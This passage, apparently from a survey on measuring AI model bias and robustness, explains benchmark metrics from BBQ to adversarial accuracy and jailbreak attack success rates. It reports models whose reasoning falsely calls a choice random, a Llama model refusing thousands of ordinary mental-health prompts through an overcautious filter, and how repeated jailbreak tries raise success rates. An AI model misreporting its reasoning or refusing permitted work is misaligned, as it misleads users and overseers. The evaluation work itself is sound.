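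The number of definite answers cancels out of the calculation, so the ambiguous score is the stereotyped answers minus the anti-stereotyped ones, divided by all the questions: (8 − 2)/100 = 0.06. Dividing by all the questions makes sense because a model that stereotypes people in 8 questions out of 100 does less harm than one that does so in 80. But a model that never answers "unknown", and gives 53 stereotyped and 47 anti-stereotyped answers, also scores 0.06. Only accuracy distinguishes this model (0%) from the one in the example (90%). Ten definite answers are also too few to establish a preference, since ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

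Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found models that look unbiased for the wrong reasons, which they call "vacuous neutrality". They tested nine small models on BBQ, and nearly all the bias scores fell within 15% of zero on a scale from −100% to 100%. The Qwen models were among the closest to zero, but their F1 score on ambiguous questions, a measure of correct answering that runs up to 100%, was only about 16%. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, mostly chose the same answer position regardless of the question. Small models can avoid this problem, as Phi-3.5-Mini did with a low bias score and an F1 above 90% on the same questions.

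An overall BBQ score also depends on how the categories are combined. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) reports that the benchmark has 15,960 questions on race combined with gender but only 864 on sexual orientation. An average over all questions would therefore give the first category 18 times the weight of the second.

### One person at a time, or a choice between two

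BBQ questions always involve two people. Other tests present one person at a time, and this difference alone can change the result. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote existing benchmarks so that each item came in both forms. In their toy example, a school is hiring a maths teacher. In the *isolated* form, the model answers yes or no to whether the school should hire Mary, and separately to whether it should hire James. In the *comparative* form, it chooses between Mary and James. Neither form gives information about the candidates' abilities, and in the main experiment the model could not decline to answer.

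The researchers measured preferences with the Parity Gap. For a set C of item pairs, and two options marked + and −, it is

PG = (1/|C|) × Σ (P⁺(c) − P⁻(c))

where P⁺(c) and P⁻(c) are the model's preferences for the two options in pair c. In the comparative form, P⁺ is the share of answers that choose the + option, averaged over both orders of the options. In the isolated form, it is the share of "yes" answers for +, divided by the sum of the "yes" shares for + and −. A gap of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means a complete one.

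Suppose the model outputs "yes" for Mary every time and for James 80% of the time. The preferences are 1/1.8 (0.56) and 0.8/1.8 (0.44), so the isolated gap is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, in Mary's favour. If the model picks Mary 80% of the time when it must pick one of them, the comparative gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Marcuzzi and colleagues focused on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss families. They told the models to reason step by step and collected 25 answers to each prompt. The table shows the size of the gender gap, regardless of direction, for two of the ten. Each isolated figure is one published figure subtracted from another, so it may be off by 0.01.

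| Benchmark | What the model judges | Llama 3.1 70B, isolated | Llama 3.1 70B, comparative | gpt-oss-120b, isolated | gpt-oss-120b, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Which sentence is odd | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| RedditBias | Which sentence is odd | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Who did something | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get a benefit | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
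| DecodingTrust | Who wrote a toxic sentence | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

With one exception, the gap was larger when the model had to choose. Models tended to follow gender stereotypes on the first three benchmarks, but they favoured women for benefits and attributed toxic sentences to men. The pattern was similar for race and religion, with some exceptions.

Part of the contrast comes from the questions themselves. A model that outputs yes for both Mary and James has an isolated gap of zero, even if it would always pick Mary when forced to choose. A model can therefore have a preference even when its isolated gap is near zero. But a large comparative gap doesn't show that the preference is strong, because the model may just be breaking ties the same way every time.

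Step-by-step reasoning made the comparative gaps larger. When the researchers asked for an immediate answer instead, Llama's gap fell from 0.77 to 0.24 on DiscrimEvalGen and from 0.26 to 0.13 on BBQ. Some models' reasoning described the choice as random, but this was often untrue. When Llama's reasoning included this claim on DiscrimEvalGen, the model picked the same group in both orders about 90% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched half the time.

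### Neutral answers and clear answers

The researchers then added "prefer not to answer" as a third option. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the ten models chose it between 80% and nearly 100% of the time. On StereoSet, none chose it more than 20% of the time, and most of the gaps barely changed. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that a neutral option only slightly affects models' preferences, and warn against treating frequent neutral answers as a sign of fairness.

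That conclusion fits StereoSet better than BBQ, where the gap shrank for nine of the ten models. It fell from 0.26 to 0.14 for Llama and from 0.34 to 0.05 for Qwen3.6-35B. These drops are hard to interpret because the formula counts an item as perfectly balanced if the model gives only neutral answers to it. The gap can therefore shrink because the model declines more often, without any change in whom it picks when it does answer. Declining is still an improvement for people whom the model would otherwise have stereotyped, but that improvement may not carry over to a product that removes the option, for example by requiring the model to name one candidate.

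Giving models clear information made much more difference. On disambiguated BBQ questions about gender, no model's gap was above 0.05 in either form, and the difference between the two forms was rarely statistically significant. The large gaps in the table therefore arise when models must choose an answer without relevant information.

### Which form matches real use?

Comparative tests resemble many real decisions, such as choosing whom to hire for one vacancy or who receives a limited number of scholarships. The candidates are often so close that a minor factor decides the outcome, and a model that always breaks ties in the same direction could disadvantage a group across thousands of employers. Comparative tests also give more consistent results. Across the models in the study, gaps on RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs had a correlation above 0.87 for gender, race and religion when the model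 had to choose. The correlations between isolated gaps were mostly not significant, partly because those gaps were so small.

Isolated tests may be more realistic, because many other uses involve one person at a time, such as a patient who describes symptoms or a customer who applies for a loan, and few employers would give a model two names and nothing else. A model forced to choose without any information will show some preference, but that preference may disappear when CVs are included, as the results for disambiguated questions suggest.

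Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend that researchers use comparative tests to look for hidden bias, and that companies ask their models isolated questions where possible. But a system that rates each applicant separately and then sorts the ratings still compares them, and tiny differences between ratings can determine who gets an interview. The test should therefore match the whole procedure, including what happens to the model's answers afterwards. The study did not cover closed commercial models, so the size of the effect in the leading ones is unknown.

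### Combinations of groups

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, yet treat some combinations of race and sex badly. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for a job, and a model accepts all the Black men and white women but nobody else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so checking race or sex alone would not reveal the problem.

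BBQ has two sets of questions for such combinations, one on race and gender and the other on race and social class. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) used them in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* to test six models, keeping only questions in which the two people differed in both respects. On the ambiguous questions about race and gender, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "unknown" almost every time, while Llama 3 did so only 24% of the time. The better models gave too few definite answers for the researchers to compare the subgroups. One of the study's metrics divides one subgroup's rate of favourable answers by another's, which gives no finite result when the second rate is zero.

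In one disambiguated question about race and class, security staff speak to a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist, then find stolen goods on the dentist. GPT-4o answered 79% of questions of this type correctly when the right answer fitted the stereotype, but 67% when it contradicted the stereotype. Gemma 3 answered 76% and 58% correctly. Clear information therefore does not always remove the effect of stereotypes, although Marcuzzi and colleagues found only small gaps for gender alone.

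### Weighting bias by harm

Benchmarks like BBQ give a stereotyped answer the same weight whether the model is chatting or helping a doctor. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tried to take the consequences into account. They collected 12 datasets from nine areas of use and gave each a weight according to the harm that bias could do. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have 1. With a fairness score s between 0 and 1 for each dataset d, and a weight w, the total is

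HALF = 100 × Σ(w_d × s_d) / Σ w_d

Of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 60.7, followed by o4-mini with 58.5 and GPT-4.1-mini with 57.9. Compared with a plain average of all 12 datasets, the weights only swap o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, and the smallest Llama model with the largest. Mekky and colleagues report that the weights changed the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fifth, but the "unweighted" scores in their comparison are the same as the models' scores on BBQ alone. GPT-4.1 is also fifth in the plain average.

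The choice of datasets mattered far more than the weights. GPT-4.1 did well on BBQ but scored only 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets, which supports testing models on the tasks they will perform. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the 3:2:1 ratio is a value judgement and invite users to set their own weights.

Weighting does not solve the problem of vacuous neutrality either. On the legal dataset, where models classify human rights cases, the three Llama models had the best fairness scores, between 0.75 and 0.78, but were the worst at the task. Their F1 scores were 12% to 25%, compared with 46% to 60% for the closed models. A model that does badly for everyone has less room to do worse for one group. On a mental health dataset, refusals distorted the scores in the opposite direction. One Llama model declined more than 6,200 prompts and received a low fairness score for its empty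 answers. Mekky and colleagues trace these refusals to an overcautious safety filter, but note that it blocked some groups, such as teenagers, more than others.

### Defining unfairness first

Like Wallach and colleagues, Truong and colleagues want a definition before a metric. For unfairness, they propose that researchers first settle three things: the harm or benefit that the output brings, the *morally arbitrary* factors that should make no difference to it, and the *morally decisive* factors that can justify a difference. A system is fair if people with the same decisive factors have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary ones:

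F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b, s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary factors, and d is the level of the decisive factors. For a model that tutors schoolchildren, b might be how much a pupil learns from an explanation, s the pupil's sex, and d what the pupil already knows. It would then be fair to give pupils simpler explanations because they are beginners, but not because they are girls.

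BBQ fits this scheme fairly well. The harm is an accusation without evidence, the social group is arbitrary, and only the facts in the story can justify naming someone. HALF's film recommendation dataset is harder to fit. Models score well on it if they suggest similar films to users with different profiles, which treats the differences between profiles as arbitrary. Some users might prefer suggestions that take their age or nationality into account, and identical lists would serve them worse. Truong and colleagues' scheme doesn't settle such disagreements, but it requires test designers to say which factors they regard as arbitrary.

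## How is robustness to harmless changes measured?

Changing "she" to "he" in a prompt can test fairness because a person's sex should usually make no difference to the answer. Robustness tests use the same method with changes that have no moral significance, such as a typo in a question or fog in a photograph. Researchers call a change to an input a perturbation if it should not affect whether the model answers correctly.

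To score robustness, researchers must decide which perturbations to include, what counts as success, and how to summarise the results. The choice of summary alone can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model answers four questions, each in two wordings. It gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right in the first wording, and questions 1 and 4 right in the second. Its average accuracy is 62.5% and its accuracy on the worse wording is 50%, but it gets only 25% of the questions right in both wordings.

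### Photographs with noise, blur and fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, an image recognition benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. A model succeeds when it gives the right label, and its results are averaged. An average suits damage that happens by chance, but the worst case matters more when an attacker chooses the damage.

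Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, a model from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate for damage of type c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet itself scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later model, scored 76.7.

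ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on undamaged photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. To find out how much of the improvement was robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged photographs before comparing the models. If damage raises AlexNet's error rate from 44% to 84% and a newer model's from 24% to 66%, the newer model has a corruption error of 66/84, or 79%, but a relative corruption error of 42/40, or 105%. ResNet-50's relative score was also 105%, so damage raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's.

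The mCE is the better measure for someone who needs a camera to make as few errors as possible in fog. The relative score is better for judging whether a new design copes with damaged images, but it can make a bad model look good, as some bias scores do. A model that mislabels every clean photograph cannot lose accuracy on damaged ones, so its relative score is a perfect 0.

Success can also mean giving the same answer as before, whether or not it is right. Hendrycks and Dietterich used this criterion for a companion benchmark of short sequences of nearly identical images. When the scale of a photograph changed slightly between frames, the model ResNet-18 changed its answer 15.6% of the time. A model can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example if it labels every image "dog".

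ImageNet-C has since become much easier. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged developers from training on the same kinds of damage, but many models now learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that high scores may therefore come from familiarity with the damage. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are small pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the models of their day "decidedly subhuman", but the best models in the new test matched or beat the best people.

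### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

A language model's score can fall when researchers reword the questions, but part of the fall may come from how they mark the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. One common way to mark multiple-choice questions is to take the option the model gives the highest probability and ignore what it writes. With this method, the Gemma-2 model's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model marked the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The rankings of four open-weight models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

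Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the marking. Careful automatic marking can work well. On a mathematics benchmark where the software recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were as stable as with the model judge.

A model's average score can stay stable even when individual answers change. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 difficult questions from the GPQA benchmark, only 52% of the questions had the same result with all 12 templates. The other 48% were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

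### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tracks such changes question by question. It uses 15 perturbations in four groups. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing small words such as "of". Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or new lines at each end of the question. Additions include a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase and an explanation of the question. The last group is paraphrases by another language model, GPT-4o. The main experiments cover six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models.

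Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered in the four riskiest ways (typos, missing words, split words and merged words), and five failed, or 0.2%. Failures typically involved a broken-up phrase such as "greater than", or a missing "of" between two quantities.

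Three experts also labelled a smaller sample and agreed with each other 89% of the time. Whenever two of them disagreed, at least one thought the question had lost something important, so the true failure rate may be well above 0.2%. The check also doesn't measure how hard the altered question is to read. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting typos, and people who could still answer such a question might make more mistakes too.

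The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging perturbation in each group. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
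| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 21.6 points, half its accuracy, when its questions had quotation marks around them. This was the worst case, and the average drop for the three kinds of padding was 9.5 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, and the average one lowered it by 3.2.

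Hua and colleagues' objection probably applies to the headline figure. The marking software accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag. When the prompts included worked examples, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its responses probably contained no answer that the software could find. Such responses are a failure in a product that depends on the format, but they are weak evidence that the model could no longer solve the problems.

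The word-level results are harder to dismiss because the two commercial models lost about as much as the open-weight ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, reducing the average drop from 2.8 points to 2.4 in a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 with three kinds of word-level change. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied split words into their code, where a stray space in a variable name stops the program from running. The harmlessness check did not cover this benchmark.

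Perturbations can also change how models rank. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for new lines. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones gives a correlation of 0.94, so the extra spaces changed the order only slightly on average, while quotation marks and new lines changed it more.

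### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and partly because the same question gets different results in different wordings. Brittlebench separates the two with a standard result about variance. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

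The first term, the part due to difficulty, is how much the model's average score over all wordings differs from question to question. The second term, the part due to wording, is how much the results for each question vary between wordings, averaged over the questions.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways. It always gets question A right, but gets question B right for only two of the wordings.

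| | Average score | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The averages, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625, which is the difficulty term. The wording term is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The two terms sum to 0.1875, so wording accounts for 0.125/0.1875, or two-thirds. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score and calculate it for each model and for each benchmark.

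Wording accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. It accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty was the main source of variance on the other four benchmarks.

The brittleness score is useful only alongside accuracy, because a model can score about 50% while changing few of its answers. Suppose a model always gets 98 questions out of 100 right, and gets the other two right in half the wordings. Its brittleness score is about 50%, because it has so few errors of any other kind. A model that always gets 50 questions right and always gets the other 50 wrong has a score of 0.

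It also depends on the list of perturbations, since harsher ones would raise it for every model. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once. Because a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, they could not separate this variation from the effect of the wording. They therefore describe the wording term as an upper limit.

### Right at least once or right every time

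Running each question several times solves that problem, but researchers must then choose how to summarise the results. For programming tasks they often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure makes sense when a test can identify the program that works. A customer service system has to get each customer's request right, so *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for such systems, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed.

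If a model gets c of n runs right, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets five runs out of six right. Its pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. All of them include at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only five of them avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

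Some researchers use a simpler formula for pass^k, (c/n)^k, which gives 0.48 in this example. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for business software tasks, includes both versions. The simpler formula tends to overestimate pass^k when there are few runs, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published a benchmark that combines repeated runs with changes to the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often leading models fail at tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a "seed" question and three variants. More than half the families include images.

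In one family, the seed task is to give the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use new pictures and replace the second letter with the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. These are bigger changes than Brittlebench's, because the correct answer changes too. Kelly and colleagues intend the variants to require the same skill and be equally difficult.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and a model judge marked the answers. A family's pass^4 score is the product of the pass^4 scores of its four questions. It estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions right in four runs each. This is strict: a model that gets 23 of the 24 runs in a family right has an accuracy of 96% but a family score of only 0.33, because the question it failed once scores 0.33 and the other three score 1.

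| Model | One try (pass@1) | Four tries at one question, all right | 16 tries in a family, at least one right | 16 tries in a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

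The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family score, which requires all 16 runs to be right. The gaps between models are also wider on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score.

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half came from inconsistency, meaning questions with mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra fails the same few questions almost every time. If its errors were spread evenly and at random, its accuracy of 97.8% would produce a family score of about 70%, but its actual score is much higher because the errors are concentrated in those few questions.

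Some variants may be harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions together had 11 wrong runs. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and found nothing ambiguous. But when models from different companies fail the same variant, the change most likely made the question harder, at least for language models.

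A model judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, especially misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

Refusals also reduced some scores, because Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the score is for. Neither a refusal nor a wrong number gives users the count of mugs they wanted, but a refusal is less likely to mislead them.

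### Easy questions that models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They chose the variants in a similar way, using seven models. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, and that rate is probably much lower. Most of the models in the final results did not exist when the researchers chose the questions, so the selection did not target them directly, but they may share weaknesses with the older models.

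The selection could also affect the ranking. Of the seven models, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to fail the same questions, this mix would make the benchmark relatively easy for OpenAI's models, which took the top two places. The results cannot show whether this effect exists or how large it is.

The questions were also harder for people than the benchmark's name suggests. Four people answered each candidate seed question without a calculator or other tools, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that were ambiguous or faulty. On the 136 remaining seeds, people still averaged only 90.8%, below the top models' 96% to 98%. People's errors were mostly slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capital letters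 in a sentence.

People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, while models did the opposite. A model's failure to count mugs is surprising because people rarely make that mistake, but it would be just as surprising if a leading model made an error copying letters, as people sometimes do.

People did not see the variants or repeat any questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, and the errors were independent, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be about 21%. Real people would probably do better, because some questions are easier than others and people may learn from repetition. Kelly and colleagues checked whether the questions that people found harder explain the models' results. When they kept only the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved, the difference between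 a model's chance of at least one success and its chance of 16 successes ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 percentage points, almost the same range as for the full set.

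## How is robustness to a deliberate adversary measured?

ImageNet-C scores models on their average performance. Someone who wants to get a malicious program past a virus scanner will search for any change that works, so security researchers measure worst-case performance instead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends measuring the worst case even where an attack is unlikely. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it.

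### The worst permitted change

*Adversarial accuracy*, also called robust accuracy, is the share of inputs a model gets right under the worst change that the rules of the test permit. For n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, it is

adversarial accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, and 1[…] is 1 if the model gives the right label and 0 if it does not. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means no colour value in the image changes by more than ε. Because the formula takes the minimum over all such changes, an image counts as 0 if any of them makes the model give the wrong label.

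On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, ε is usually 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The adversary can change each value by up to 8, which should not change what the picture shows. Another common rule limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary can change a few pixels a lot if it leaves the rest almost untouched.

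Carlini and colleagues call the full set of rules, covering the adversary's goals, knowledge and permitted changes, a threat model. A malware writer, for instance, wants a scanner to pass a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious. Researchers usually assume that the adversary knows exactly how the model works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the adversary learns the secret.

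The limit on the size of a change is partly a convenience. Someone writing malware, for example, can change as much of the program as they like, provided that it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues accept that a model that resists small changes may not resist realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

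### Upper and lower bounds

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each of which can be set to up to 17 levels within the limit, so the number of permitted changes has almost 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, and exact mathematical shortcuts work only for small models. Researchers instead run *attacks*, which are programs that search for a change that fools the model. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a change that works, so the measured score is only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy.

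Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly. Attack A makes the model misclassify 30 of those 95, which leaves a score of 65%. Adding attack B, which succeeds on 15 images that A missed, lowers the score to 50% although the model is the same. If B succeeds on 25 images in total, including 10 on which A also succeeds, it may look like the weaker attack, and a developer who used only B would report 70%.

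A lower bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change can make the model mislabel a particular image. If researchers can certify 42 of the 100 images, the true figure lies between 42% and 50%, and the other eight images are undecided. This bound is often far below the true figure, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. One model trained this way has a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and a score of 32.64% under attack, so its adversarial accuracy is known almost exactly. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

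### How weak attacks inflated early scores

A developer who tests a defence with a weak attack gets a high score. Many attacks rely on the model's gradient, which describes how its error responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, but small changes to the image can still fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect.

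*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models, and all but one scored lower than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One digit-recognition model fell from 64.25% to zero.

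AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a set of public leaderboards (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The leaderboards' organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They exclude some kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust, such as those whose answers vary at random. They also publish the result of any stronger attack that researchers devise for a particular model.

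Such tailored attacks are sometimes necessary. The defence k-Winners-Take-All had an adversarial accuracy of 52.4% according to its developers. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, although one of its four attacks failed on every image. The most effective of the four uses only the model's outputs, and when Croce and colleagues ran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when this attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, because that suggests the gradients are misleading.

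### Where RobustBench stands now

The table shows five entries from RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where ε is 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score under AutoAttack | Lowest score under any known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Model trained for certification (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
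| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best score in early 2021 was 66.56%, so the record rose by about seven points in three years, and it has not changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued the 186 models on four of the leaderboards in July 2026 and found none more recent than 2024. The leaderboards therefore document research up to 2024 well, but they are a poor guide to what developers could achieve now.

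MeanSparse would lead under AutoAttack alone, and Bunzel calls it the most robust model on that basis. RobustBench ranks it second because a tailored attack reduced its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories, a tailored attack on another version of MeanSparse cut its score from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the leader's 42.66%. RobustBench's ranking is better because each attack gives an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and the lower bound of the two is closer to it. The 0.6-point lead on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because researchers may not have tried as hard to attack the top model.

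Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Bunzel compared 30 robust models with undefended models of the same design and found the robust ones 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, about six points more than the top model on RobustBench. If attacks reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, as they do for the one in the table, the robust model would make fewer mistakes overall only when adversaries altered more than about 7% of the images.

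### Attack success rates for language models

A limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent for text, and an adversary who talks to a chatbot can write anything. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate* instead. They collect harmful requests, such as asking for help with a phishing website, and apply a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The rate is the share of requests for which the jailbreak works, so a lower rate is better. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, found no agreed metrics or definitions in this field, which makes studies hard to compare.

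An attack's success rate depends on what the test allows the adversary to do. Some tests let the adversary see the model's inner workings or change settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. A high rate in such a test may matter a great deal for a model that anyone can download, but less for a chatbot whose users can do neither.

The number of tries matters even more. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

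1 − (1 − p)^K

A method that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and about a 98% chance in 392 tries.

The formula applies to one request at a time, so an average success rate is not enough to predict the effect of more tries. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success on each try. After 100 tries at each, about 63 requests will have succeeded at least once. If instead one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average success rate per try is also 1%, but more tries add no further successful requests.

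Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a less extreme version of this in Llama 2, an older open-weight model. They gave it 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, 49 times each. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% under most settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

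### Can published success rates be compared?

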